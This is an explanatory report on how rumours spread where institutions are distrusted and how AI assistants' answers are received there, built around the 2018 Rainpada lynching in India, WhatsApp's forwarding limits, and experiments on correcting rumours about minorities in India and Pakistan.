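# How AI assistants' answers are received where institutions are distrusted

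## Rumour, distrust and the authority of AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, the assistant on the social network X, answer questions in ordinary language. People use them to write letters and do homework, and a growing minority use them to follow the news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its 2026 report. According to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, 10% of people now use chatbots for news every week, up from 7%, while trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. These figures do not show that one change caused the other.

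In many places, people distrust the government, the police and the courts as well as the news. They have few accepted ways to settle whether an alarming claim is true, and some now ask an AI assistant. The claim may be trivial, or it may be as serious as the rumour that strangers were kidnapping children, which preceded a series of mob killings in India in 2017 and 2018. Such killings are vigilante violence, in which private people claim to punish or prevent a wrong in place of the state. A wrong answer about such a rumour could contribute to violence if people believe it and cannot check it.

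### Low-trust information ecosystems

A low-trust information ecosystem is a setting in which many people distrust the government, police, courts or news media that would normally settle what is true. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, treats trust as the belief that another person or an institution will behave as well as one expects. Distrust in this sense need not be a mistake, since someone whose local police take bribes has a reason to doubt what the police announce.

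People rarely distrust every institution equally. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports a survey of 33 member countries, carried out mostly in late 2025, in which 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had little or none. More people trusted the police and courts. In Greece, 44% trusted the police, 25% the parliament and 19% the news media, according to the Greek news site ot.gr's (2026) report on the same survey. A Greek reader might well accept a police statement but doubt the newspaper that printed it. The survey covered no country in South Asia or Africa, so its results cannot be used to estimate trust in India, Pakistan or Kenya.

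The effects of distrust depend on which institution people distrust. Distrust of the government weakens official denials, especially when the government has a stake in the matter, as it does in an election. Distrust of the news media weakens corrections, which tell people that a claim they may have heard is false or unsupported. Distrust of the police can lead people to deal with a suspect themselves, because they do not expect officers to come, or to act if they do.

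People can trust their neighbours without trusting institutions, although the OECD counts trust in other people among the things that can predispose someone to trust institutions. The residents of a village may doubt everything they hear from the capital and believe almost anything they hear from each other. Rumours can spread easily there because residents hear them from people they trust, while the denials come from people they distrust. If residents also distrust strangers or a particular group of neighbours, those people can become the suspects in the rumour.

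### Why rumours grow where people doubt official answers

A rumour is an unverified claim passed from person to person, which may turn out to be true or false, though everyday speech uses the word for untrue claims. Prochaska, Vera and colleagues (2024), in *Misleading Ourselves*, follow the sociologist Jean-Noël Kapferer in holding that a claim is a rumour because its source is unofficial, not because it is false. Kapferer defines a rumour as information that official sources have not yet publicly confirmed or denied. This definition works less well where few people believe official sources, because a claim can keep circulating among people who do not believe a ministry's denial.

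Tamotsu Shibutani's account fits this case better. Shibutani was an American sociologist whom the US government interned at the Tule Lake camp in 1942, along with other Japanese Americans. In his 1966 book on rumour, *Improvised News*, he argued that people in an unclear situation that matters to them pool what they know, guess at the rest, and arrive together at an explanation they can act on. They do this when they want more news than the official channels supply. The shortage can arise because the authorities are silent or because nobody believes what they say. In the second case, more announcements of the same kind will not end it.

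An older formula makes a similar point. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in 1947 that the amount of rumour in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

R ∝ i × a

Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, a rumour needs both. Neither can be measured in units, so the formula is better read as a claim about necessary conditions than as a calculation. A report of child kidnappers is important to every parent in a district, and its ambiguity depends partly on whether anyone can say, and be believed, that no child is missing. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015) describes an early study, involving US President Franklin D. Roosevelt, in which an official announcement by a reputable person strongly influenced how accurate people thought a rumour was. The person's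 reputation matters because an announcement reduces ambiguity only for those who trust the person making it.

*Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* (2016) uses a definition from Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia, in which rumours arise amid ambiguity, danger or potential threat and help people make sense of risk and manage it. This motive helps to explain why sensible people pass on warnings they only half believe. To the sender, a false alarm seems to do little harm, while withholding a warning might mean losing a child. The sender seldom considers the harm to the person accused in the rumour.

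People settle on explanations that seem plausible given what they already believe, whether or not those explanations are accurate. Prochaska and colleagues studied how this worked in rumours about the US elections of 2020 and 2022, coding about 1,000 tweets on ten rumours. In Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020, voters correctly noticed that the ink of felt-tip pens bled through their ballots. Online audiences took this as evidence of a plot to stop conservative votes from being counted, although officials had designed the ballots for those pens and the bleeding did not invalidate a vote. In 2022, people interpreted faulty counting machines in the same county in a similar way. Prochaska and colleagues use the term "deep story" for the underlying account, in this case one of stolen elections, that governs which explanations of a new event seem reasonable. They selected prominent rumours for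 their sample, so it illustrates how people reasoned in public but does not measure how many were persuaded. Still, it suggests that a correction, whoever issues it, may resolve the question about the ink without changing the belief that elections are stolen.

### A forwarded message and an assistant's reply

Many of these rumours spread on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. India was already its largest market in July 2018, with 200 million users (Meyer, 2018). WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end by default, so only the sender and recipients can read them. The company, the police and newspapers cannot search private chats for dangerous rumours. Fact-checkers therefore depend on recipients to show them what is circulating, and some run tiplines, messaging accounts to which people forward claims for checking.

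WhatsApp users can forward a message to another chat with a couple of taps, and the copy does not carry the original author's name. WhatsApp has gradually made forwarding slower and more visible. In July 2018 it began to label forwarded messages so that recipients could see that the sender had not written them. That month it also began testing a limit in India that let users forward a message to only five chats at once. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019, according to a later update to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). After five forwards, a message counts as frequently forwarded and shows a double arrow, according to WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp*. Since April 2020 users have been able to send such a message to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp's own figures show that its earlier limits reduced forwards worldwide by 25%, but this includes all forwards,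 even prayers and jokes, so it does not show how far false claims declined.

An assistant's reply reaches a person in a different way.

| | Forwarded WhatsApp message | Assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A contact passes it on; the recipient seldom knows the author | A company's system generates it on request |
| Who else sees it | Everyone in the chat, in identical words | Usually nobody; a neighbour who asks may get a different answer |
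| Can one question it? | One can ask the contact, who may know no more | One can ask for reasons and sources, but the same system supplies them |
| Signs of error | A forwarding label, sometimes crude wording or an old photograph | Often none: right and wrong answers can be equally fluent |

A forwarded message gains credibility from the relative or friend who sent it. An AI assistant's answer has no such sender, so its credibility has to come from something else, perhaps past answers that proved useful or a belief that machines don't take sides. People who distrust officials and journalists may favour an assistant because it is neither. Kapania and colleagues (2022), who interviewed people in India, used the term "AI authority" for the accepted power of AI to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do.

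An assistant can be less independent of distrusted institutions than it seems. When it answers a question about an event a few hours old, it usually has to rely on what it can find online, which may be a police statement and two newspaper reports. The user may then accept from the assistant a claim that he or she would have rejected from the police. This helps if the claim is true, but if the police were wrong or lying, the user has lost the protection that distrust would have given. An assistant's successes on other subjects do not settle how reliable it is on a fresh local rumour, where the difficulty is often a lack of evidence.

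An assistant's answer is also usually more private than a WhatsApp forward. In a WhatsApp group, a member who knows the accused man can object in front of everyone who received the accusation. An assistant's private answer has no other readers who could object, although other users can read and dispute Grok's replies to posts on X. A user can also paste a private answer into a group, where it becomes a forward again, now with the assistant's name attached.

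The last row of the table is probably the most troublesome for users. They need calibration, which means that an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers given with 90% confidence, about ninety should be right. A general disclaimer does not provide this. OpenAI's *1-800-ChatGPT*, the help page for using ChatGPT by phone or WhatsApp, warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and advises people to check important information. Because the warning applies equally to every answer, it cannot help anyone pick out the wrong ones. An assistant can also decline to answer. It refuses when a policy excludes the subject, as with some questions about elections, and abstains when the evidence does not settle the matter. Users may be unable to tell which has happened, though only an abstention carries any information about the rumour.

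### Which assistants work inside WhatsApp

A person who receives a rumour on WhatsApp can check it most easily without leaving the app, but few AI assistants are available there. Until January 2026 the options included ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller services Luzia and Poke, according to the EU's competition commissioner Ribera (2026) in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. Meta then shut out every general-purpose assistant except its own, Meta AI. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access for rivals while it investigates.

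Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), last updated on 15 October, sets out the current rules. Meta allows rival assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. At present that means the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Türkiye, where access is free, and Brazil, where Meta charges the provider for each message. India, Pakistan and the countries of Africa are not included. OpenAI offers ChatGPT on WhatsApp only in the European Economic Area, as determined by the country code of the user's number.

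The ban covers services whose main offering is AI and exempts those in which AI is incidental. Meta decides which is which "in its sole discretion", according to terms quoted by Brazil's competition authority, CADE (2026), in an opinion on the case. A fact-checkers' tipline that uses some AI to sort incoming claims would probably be allowed. An Indian user who wants a general assistant inside WhatsApp can use only Meta AI, and has to switch to another app or website to ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok about a claim.

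### When credibility is unwarranted

A source has unwarranted credibility on a kind of question when people believe it more than its reliability on such questions justifies. To show that distrust of institutions gives AI assistants unwarranted credibility, researchers have to establish both that people trust an assistant more than its reliability justifies and that this excess trust is linked to their distrust of institutions.

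Measuring the excess requires knowing how often an assistant is right and how likely users think it is to be right, on the same kind of question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant is right about 70 of every 100 local rumours, and that users on average think its answers are 90% likely to be right. The excess is then 20 percentage points. An opinion survey alone cannot measure this, because it does not show how often the assistant is right. A respondent who rates an assistant at 7 out of 10 and the government at 3 may be judging both correctly, and someone who turns from a police force that often lies to an assistant that is right 70% of the time has chosen sensibly. Averages can also mislead, because users may believe the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. Overreliance is therefore worth examining separately. It means acting on an assistant's wrong answer when the person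 would have done better to check or ignore it.

Linking overestimates of an assistant's accuracy to distrust requires comparing people who distrust institutions with people who trust them. Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers are accurate. If people who distrust the police and the press put the figure at 90%, and people who trust them put it at 75% for the same answers, distrust is a plausible cause of the difference. If both groups say 90%, the overestimate has some other source, perhaps fluent prose, enthusiasm for technology, or the lack of anything else to consult in the user's language. Even a difference between the groups could reflect age or schooling, so an experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation. Distrust might also lower people's estimates, since a person who distrusts institutions in general may also distrust a large foreign company and its assistant.

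The choice of remedy depends on whether people believe assistants too readily because the answers are fluent or because they distrust institutions. If fluency is the cause, better-calibrated wording could reduce the excess belief for everyone. If distrust is the cause, citing a police statement, even a true one, might lower belief in an answer among people who turned to the assistant to avoid the police.

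## Child-kidnapping rumours and mob killings in India, 2017–2018

On Sunday 1 July 2018, a crowd in Rainpada, a village of about a thousand people in the western Indian state of Maharashtra, beat five strangers to death. The attackers took them for child kidnappers after weeks of warnings on WhatsApp. Dozens of similar attacks took place across India in 2017 and 2018. AI assistants played no part, since ChatGPT did not yet exist, but what the villagers could have found out that morning bears on what an assistant could tell people in the same position now.

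### From a video to five deaths

One video that circulated in the district showed rows of dead children while a man warned in Hindi that outsiders were stealing children for their organs. The children had died in a chemical attack on Ghouta, in Syria, in August 2013, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center, a US organisation that funds journalism. Another clip ended by telling viewers to share it in all their groups and insulted anyone who did not.

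Young people who had moved to towns for work or study sent the videos to their home villages. A student interviewed in BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* belonged to a village group whose members included the council head, a police liaison and several prominent families. Once people like these had seen a warning, it spread further by word of mouth. Sakharam Pawar, a member of Rainpada's council who could not read and owned only a basic phone, had been hearing the rumour from neighbours and their children for months. In a hamlet six miles away, frightened parents stayed home from the fields and stopped sending their children to school.

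The five victims belonged to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms and has long faced ostracism. They came from Solapur, about 300 miles away, and got off a bus at about nine in the morning on their way to the weekly market. One of them gave a young girl a biscuit. A 22-year-old student stopped the men and began questioning them, and others joined in.

It is unclear how the questions turned into a beating. When Pawar went to see what the noise was, about 40 people were hitting the men with slippers, stones and fists. A few hundred others cheered, and dozens filmed. A small group pleaded with the attackers to wait for the police. Pawar and a few others fought their way through, got the men into the council office, locked them in and barred the windows. The crowd outside grew into the thousands. Some people then broke down the door and killed the men with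 sticks, bricks and office furniture.

The police arrived late and in small numbers. According to the officers' account in Firstpost's *Dhule lynching* (2018), six of them set out after hearing of the attack at about ten. They reached the village around noon and found more than 3,000 people there. The Pulitzer Center puts their departure just after eleven. The crowd injured three officers, scattered when the police charged with batons, and soon regrouped. By then the five men were lying motionless. People in the crowd threatened to burn the officers and their vehicle unless the officers let them see for themselves that the men were dead.

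Police used the bystanders' videos to identify suspects and arrested 28 people. BuzzFeed News reported that the suspects admitted the attack and blamed the rumour videos, but a jailer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that all of them denied taking part. A court later sentenced seven men to life imprisonment. According to Sadaf Modak of the Indian Express, the victims had already told the local police that they were in the village to beg because of famine at home. The police could therefore have answered the crowd's questions about who the men were.

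The police warned the whole district only after the killings. Two hours after the killings, officers went to the newsroom of a local cable channel and ordered it to broadcast a warning, which ran for 48 hours to an audience of more than 100,000. The authorities also cut off the internet for a day and set up a pyramid of WhatsApp groups, with each police station responsible for 100 villages. M. Ramkumar, then the district's police chief, told BuzzFeed News that the police had been trying since May to think of ways to warn people. Students who offered to tour the villages with a street play against rumours asked for police protection, in case audiences mistook them for kidnappers.

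### Counting the dead

Nobody kept an official tally of deaths from these rumours. The most widely used count comes from IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, whose analysis appears in BOOM's *Child-Lifting Rumours* (2018). IndiaSpend collected and cross-checked English-language news reports and found 69 attacks between 1 January 2017 and 5 July 2018, in which mobs killed 33 people and injured at least 99. No evidence of kidnapping emerged in any of these cases. The team found only one such attack from 2010 to 2016, in 2012.

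Other counts gave similar totals for somewhat different periods and kinds of rumour. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* verified at least 31 deaths over two years. Both counts rely on reports in English-language newspapers, so they probably miss attacks in remote districts, and some of the increase after 2016 may reflect editors' growing interest. The home ministry told parliament that mobs had killed 45 people in 40 lynchings in nine states between 2014 and early March 2018, but it gave no motives, so its figures don't show how many of these deaths followed kidnapping rumours.

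According to IndiaSpend, more than half of the attacks killed nobody. Odisha had 15 attacks and one death, while Jharkhand had two attacks and seven deaths. What people do after a crowd forms can therefore greatly affect whether the victim survives. In the southern state of Telangana, a mob seized a factory worker after women in a village saw a stranger and feared he was a kidnapper. Scroll.in reported that he survived because a villager called the police.

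Recorded kidnappings explain little of this pattern. Jharkhand ranked nineteenth in India for child abductions in 2016, and IndiaSpend found no attacks in Uttar Pradesh, which ranked first. The Times of India (2018), by contrast, described the affected states as among those with high abduction figures. Parents had some grounds for fear, since recorded kidnappings and abductions of children across India rose by 41% between 2014 and 2016. The true number may be higher, because many families hesitate to go to the police.

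### Did WhatsApp cause the killings?

The Indian government mostly blamed WhatsApp. Two days after Rainpada, the information technology ministry said the company could not escape responsibility, and one of its officials later compared WhatsApp to a gun manufacturer. Ramkumar pointed out that 26 of the 28 people arrested were in their early twenties and used the app. That proves little by itself, since WhatsApp was popular with young people throughout the area. In IndiaSpend's data, news reports traced 77% of the 69 attacks to false claims on social media but named WhatsApp as the source in only 19. The true share could be larger, because outsiders cannot see private chats.

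Researchers at the London School of Economics looked at the people who pass such messages on. Banaji and Bhat, in *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, describe fieldwork in 2019 in four large states: Karnataka, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh. Their team reached about 275 WhatsApp users, through 65 in-depth interviews and 16 focus groups, and interviewed ten experts from fields such as fact-checking, policing and journalism. They also collected more than 1,000 pieces of content that participants had received, and sorted the misleading messages into a typology:

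| Type of message | Examples |
|---|---|
| Overwhelming content | Accidents, corpses, lynchings, supposed child kidnappings |
| Nationalism and bigotry | Attacks on Muslims, Dalits (the castes once called untouchable) or opposition politicians |
| Religion | Claims that one faith is superior, staged or mislabelled scenes of sacrilege |
| Gender | Sexual violence, jokes and rumours about women |
| Miscellaneous | Recipes, home remedies, comedy, spam |

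The miscellaneous messages did not lead to violence, but Banaji and Bhat argue that receiving so many of them every day got people used to forwarding without checking. Shocking content, by contrast, upset people so much that some felt driven to share it.

The study's main finding is that prejudice and ideology, more than ignorance or digital illiteracy, explain why people spread most of the messages that help to form mobs. Upper- and middle-caste Hindu men who were comfortable with technology were more likely to share hateful messages, while women, Muslims, Dalits and people with few technical skills were less likely. This contradicts a common view among officials, one of whom told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that phones had become smarter than the people holding them.

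However, this finding fits attacks over the alleged slaughter of cows, which Hindus hold sacred, better than it fits Rainpada. Banaji and Bhat saw no clear pattern in the religion or caste of attackers and victims in cases involving child-kidnapping rumours. People forwarded these warnings because they mistrusted strangers in general and trusted the person or group that had sent them. Some had doubts but kept quiet out of respect for the sender. The victims at Rainpada had low standing, so prejudice may still have affected whom the villagers suspected.

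The study's sample is not representative of Indian WhatsApp users because local organisations introduced the researchers to participants. Participants also chose which messages to show. A research award from WhatsApp paid for the work, which might raise a suspicion that the researchers went easy on the company, though they asked it to take its responsibility for the deaths seriously and to let users share messages with only one group at a time.

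Banaji and Bhat conclude that commentators have overestimated the influence of communications technology and underestimated that of television news, ministers' speeches and local conditions. Others reached a similar view from different evidence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed to the normalisation of vigilante violence, including 29 deaths linked to cow protection. *India's Lynching Epidemic and the Problem With Blaming Tech* (Madrigal, 2018) blamed long-standing social divisions and government failures.

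WhatsApp was probably one of several contributing causes. It spread the videos quickly from the towns to the villages and hid who had made them. In almost every case that Banaji and Bhat reviewed, people also used a messaging app to gather the mob and to share footage of the violence afterwards. But almost none of WhatsApp's Indian users joined a mob, and the rumour was just as well known among villagers without smartphones.

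The evidence that distrust of institutions contributed is weaker, because it consists mostly of expert opinion. The sociologist Dipankar Gupta told The Times of India that rumours grow when official information is lacking, and that the state's loss of credibility leads people to seek reprisal instead of justice. Slow courts may have added to the distrust. A court in the state of Jharkhand took until October 2025 to sentence five men to life imprisonment for a lynching in May 2017, according to Avenue Mail's *Jamshedpur Court Sentences Five to Life Imprisonment in 2017 Nagadih Lynching Case*.

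Not everyone distrusted the police. Some of the false warnings were forged police bulletins, which would make little sense if readers doubted everything the police announced. At Rainpada, some villagers wanted to wait for the police, while others attacked police officers. Nobody measured how trust differed between the two groups, so the case cannot show whether distrust explains their different behaviour.

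### Forwarding limits and their effect

Within weeks of the Rainpada killings, WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages and limited forwarding to five chats. It also removed the button for quickly forwarding photos and videos in India, and ran advertisements in newspapers and on the radio. The company said Indians forwarded more messages than users in any other country.

Many people in Rainpada's district would not have noticed the changes at first, because they used old versions of WhatsApp. They copied apps from phone to phone to avoid needing a Google account. When BuzzFeed News checked a dozen young people's phones, only one had the latest version. The limit also counted a group as one chat. Someone could no longer send a video to twenty groups at once, but a single forward to the right village group could still reach the whole village by word of mouth.

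No study has established how the limits affected killings, but death counts allow a rough comparison. IndiaSpend had counted 34 deaths by early July 2018, including one from 2012. Scroll.in counted 44 between 2012 and August 2019. Both databases drew on the English-language press. If the two counts used the same rules, about ten people died in the year or so after early July 2018, compared with 33 in the previous eighteen months.

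The limits may not have caused this large drop. Over the same period, police made arrests and issued warnings, and the authorities cut off the internet more often, with 130 shutdowns across India in 2018 by early December, up from 79 in all of 2017. The killings also continued. In August 2019, seven months after WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide, mobs in the state of Bihar killed five people in eight attacks. Police said no child was missing in those areas.

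### Rumours and violence since 2024

False rumours have also led to violence outside India, including rumours spread publicly rather than in private messages. On 29 July 2024, a teenager stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. Social media users spread an invented name for the suspect and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The police said the name was wrong and that he had been born in Cardiff. A crowd still attacked officers near the town's mosque the next evening, and riots followed in other towns, where people attacked hotels housing asylum seekers. Unlike the villagers of Rainpada, the rioters could easily have found an official denial on their phones.

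A more recent case from India involves AI directly, though as a tool for making false images rather than a source of answers. On 28 September 2026, crowds threw stones at police in Ujjain, Madhya Pradesh, and the police fired tear gas. Kumar (2026), in *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, blames the whole clash on an AI-generated video showing the complete demolition of a mosque, the Shahi Masjid, but does not say who examined the video.

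Stronger sources confirm the clashes but suggest a more complicated cause. The authorities did plan to demolish part of the mosque to widen a road, and protests had begun the Saturday before, according to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026). The night before the clashes, the mosque committee reportedly agreed to remove that section itself. In IANS's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid issue already resolved* (2026), the city's qazi, a Muslim religious official, confirmed the agreement and urged people to ignore rumours.

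The Hindi newspaper Jagran reported that AI-made pictures and videos had played a part, along with misleading messages. The police opened a case against people who had posted inflammatory material. Some of the posts did not need AI to make. According to Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026), short videos announced that an earthmover had arrived and called people to the mosque. The authorities had brought earthmovers and then reportedly withdrawn them, so the announcement may have been true at first but out of date by the morning.

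AI-made images may well have increased the anger in Ujjain, but these reports do not show that a video started the clashes. The police, who were involved in the clashes, also had an interest in blaming online agitators. They named social media creators among the first seven suspects, according to Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026). They later had more than 100 accounts and pages blocked, according to Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026).

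### Where a different answer could have changed the outcome

The events that ended at Rainpada began when people in the towns received a video and had to decide whether to pass it on. They could have learned that it was misleading. In May 2017, Karen Rebelo, a fact-checker in Mumbai, had reported that the photographs of dead children came from Syria and that a clip of a man on a motorbike snatching a boy from the street came from a Pakistani charity's campaign about missing children. Someone had cut the ending, in which the rider brings the boy back. Rebelo found the full version by searching YouTube.

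Her article did not reach enough people. The motorbike clip circulated again in 2018, and reports linked it to one killing in Tamil Nadu and two in Assam. Fact-checkers have since tried to reach WhatsApp users through tiplines. An assistant that recognised the photographs could have given the same answer, but only to people who asked. One young man in the district received the Syrian video in May and did not forward it, but he then saw others share it.

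Parents in the villages needed to know whether kidnappers were active nearby, and tracing the photographs to Syria would not have told them. The local police were best placed to say whether any child was missing, but they did not warn the whole district until after the killings. An assistant without a local report to draw on would have had to decline to answer. Searching for a second source could have made matters worse, since Banaji and Bhat found that people who did so sometimes came across the same false stories in the mainstream media. An assistant that summarised such coverage would have seemed to confirm the rumour.

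When the student stopped the five men, no search could have told him who they were. The police had been told, though, and a phone call to them might have been enough if the people asking had been willing to believe the reply. After the beating began, information probably mattered much less. The men's lives then depended on the few villagers who tried to protect them and on how soon the police arrived. By their own account, the officers heard of the attack at about ten and reached the village around noon.

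## Correcting rumours about minorities in India and Pakistan

A fact-checker had traced the videos that frightened parents around Rainpada, but nobody knows whether hearing this would have changed what people there thought of the attack. In *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) tested whether people in India and Pakistan approve less of a mob attack after learning that the rumour behind it was false. The rumours in the study were about religious minorities, whom many respondents already thought badly of.

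### The experiment in Uttar Pradesh and Punjab

Between September and November 2022, interviewers visited 1,800 Hindus in western Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and 1,500 people, mostly Sunni Muslims, in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Each respondent listened through headphones to three short newscasts, which the researchers had modelled on real cases. In every story, a rumour spread on social media and a mob then attacked the accused person or his neighbourhood. The headphones kept relatives and neighbours from listening in and spared interviewers from having to read such stories aloud in people's homes.

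The three rumours in India were that a Muslim man had abducted a Hindu woman to marry and convert her (a conspiracy theory known as "love jihad"), that a Muslim had transported cow meat, and that Muslims were deliberately spreading COVID-19. The rumours in Pakistan were that a man had posted blasphemy online, burned a Quran or torn down religious posters. The researchers left the victim's religion out of the Pakistani stories because they thought it unethical to single out one group.

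A random half of the newscasts included a correction. In the abduction story, listeners heard that reporters from several Hindi news channels, among them Aaj Tak, Zee News and NDTV, had spent a month investigating. The reporters had interviewed dozens of people, including police officers, eyewitnesses and neighbours, and found that the couple had married for love. The newscast ended with the line "The mob violence took place because of false information." The other listeners heard nothing about whether the rumour was true. Most fact-checking experiments use a one-line correction, but the researchers wrote a stronger one because they first wanted to find out whether any correction could work.

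The newscasts also varied in what they reported about the authorities. In a third of them the police began investigating the alleged crime, in another third the police arrested members of the mob, and the rest did not mention the police. In one story per country, half the respondents also saw a real tweet telling people not to take the law into their own hands. In India the tweet came from Prime Minister Narendra Modi and accompanied the cow story, and in Pakistan it came from Imran Khan, by then a former prime minister, and accompanied the story about posters.

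After each newscast, respondents said how accurate they thought the rumour was, how strongly they supported the attackers, how strongly their neighbours would support them, and whether they wanted the mob punished. The question about neighbours let people report approval they might not admit was their own.

### Effects on belief and on support for the mob

The corrections lowered belief in all six rumours. They also reduced support for the attackers, by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan. These are relative changes, and they make the two countries look more different than they were. The appendix to *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* gives the effects in points, after adjusting for district:

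| Outcome | Effect of the correction in India | Effect of the correction in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Own support for the attackers (1–10) | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Neighbours' expected support (1–10) | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Wish to see the mob punished (1–4) | +0.06 | +0.17 |

Support fell by similar amounts in both countries, but the percentage drop was larger in Pakistan, mainly because support there started lower. Across all newscasts, respondents' own support averaged 4.7 out of 10 in Uttar Pradesh and 2.2 in Punjab. The effect on the wish for punishment was very small in India and clearly larger in Pakistan.

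None of these shifts is large, and a sizeable share of respondents still supported the attack after hearing that the victim was innocent. But a single newscast produced the shifts, on a subject where one might have expected no change at all.

Respondents in India left about a fifth of the questions on their own support unanswered, while those in Pakistan answered almost all of them. If people who approved of the mob were more likely to skip these questions, the true level of support in India could be higher than 4.7. The researchers re-ran the analysis with estimates for the missing answers, and the correction still had an effect.

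The cow story was an exception. The correction reduced Indian respondents' belief in the rumour but not their support for the violence, and they supported the attackers more in this case than in the other two. Badrinathan and colleagues suggest that corrections may fail where a rumour is especially prominent or tied to party politics. In northern India, cow protection is both. The Indian media also report attacks over cows more often than any other kind, so a successful correction would probably have mattered most here.

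### What the police and politicians did

Across all the newscasts, reports of police action did not change support for the mob in either country. This seems to contradict the view that people turn to vigilantes because they expect nothing from the state, but half of those newscasts also contained a correction. In the uncorrected half, hearing that the police had arrested members of the mob reduced Indian respondents' support for it by 0.40 points. That is almost as large as the correction's effect in the full sample, though the estimate is less precise. In Pakistan the fall was 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

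News of the arrests also increased Indians' support for punishing the mob by 0.09 points on the four-point scale, compared with 0.06 for the correction. They may have taken the arrests as evidence that the rumour was false, since the police would seem less likely to arrest people who had attacked a real criminal. Once a correction had shown that the rumour was false, news of the arrests had little further effect on their view of the attack itself.

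News of a police investigation into the alleged crime, which did not indicate whether the rumour was true, had no such effect, with or without a correction.

Badrinathan and colleagues think that Indians and Pakistanis may have reacted differently to the arrests because they trust the police to different degrees. This is a guess, because their survey asked about trust in the courts, the national government and the media but not the police. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who distrust the police discount what the police do.

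Khan's tweet reduced support for the mob, even though about as many respondents felt coldly towards him as warmly. More than half the Indian sample gave Modi the highest possible rating, 100 out of 100, yet his tweet had no effect. The researchers suspect that Modi's supporters did not think he meant it, since his party has promoted politicians who make hostile statements about Muslims. The supporters may have taken the tweet as a message for foreign readers. But the obstacle may have been the subject rather than the speaker, because Modi's tweet appeared only with the cow story, where the journalists' correction did not reduce support either.

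### Why prejudice did not block the corrections

Respondents openly reported distrusting the religious minorities to which they did not belong. On a four-point scale, Indian respondents rated their trust in Hindus at 3.6 on average and their trust in Muslims at 1.9. The researchers had predicted that corrections would work better on people who trusted the minority more, but they found no such difference in either country.

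In contrast, one check in the appendix found that the correction reduced support more among Indian respondents who were comfortable having Muslims as close friends. This was the only significant result among eight such tests, so it may be due to chance. Tests for differences between subgroups also need more data than tests of an average effect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. It is safer to conclude that the correction also worked on prejudiced people than that it worked equally well on everyone.

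This can be reconciled with Banaji and Bhat's finding that prejudice drives the sharing of hateful messages. Prejudice can affect how many people initially believe and forward a rumour, while a correction lowers belief from its starting level. If prejudiced people rated their support for a mob at 6 and others at 4, a correction that lowered both ratings by half a point would work equally well on both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged.

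The cow story also fits, because respondents changed their minds about the facts but not about the violence. For some of them, the accusation may have been a pretext, and Badrinathan and colleagues accept that their design cannot rule this out.

Correcting a rumour may also leave people's opinion of the minority unchanged. *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in the Indian state of West Bengal after its 2021 elections. Respondents who were asked about the other community after seeing a false message that played on group divisions were more hostile than those asked beforehand, and a correction did not undo this. In an interview for American University's *How Does Misinformation Impact Support for Vigilante Violence?* (2024), Badrinathan said that specific claims can be corrected, but that the broader stories built on stereotypes are much harder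 to debunk. People may therefore accept that one accusation was false and remain just as ready to believe the next.

### From attitudes to behaviour

The experiment measured what people said about an attack, not whether they would join one or try to stop it. The researchers chose not to ask about taking part, for ethical reasons. They argue that approval still matters because governments that depend on the majority may be lenient with mobs that the majority supports. That is plausible, but it concerns what happens after an attack. The correction also came after the violence, and it described a month of reporting by several newsrooms, so nobody could have offered a similar one to the crowd at Rainpada.

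Respondents also had little chance of missing the correction, because interviewers checked that they had understood each newscast and summarised it for those who had not (11% in India and 4% in Pakistan). The experiment did not test how to get corrections to people in everyday life. Respondents answered straight away, so the effect may have faded within days. The questions covered only the attack in the story, not vigilantism in general.

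Facebook, whose parent company also owns WhatsApp, funded the research. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and published their data, which makes it harder to suspect them of choosing convenient results. *Seeds of Discord*, a later conference paper by Siddiqui, Chauchard and Badrinathan, also draws on focus groups and interviews. It reports that corrections reduce support for "some forms of vigilantism", and that party loyalty and people's views of the state are also important predictors of anti-democratic attitudes.

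### Corrections from other WhatsApp users

In a private WhatsApp chat, a correction usually has to come from another member. *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!" Social Corrections of Misinformation in India* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2024) tested such corrections online with about 5,100 people. Participants saw invented screenshots of a group chat in which one user posted a rumour and, in most versions, a second user disputed it.

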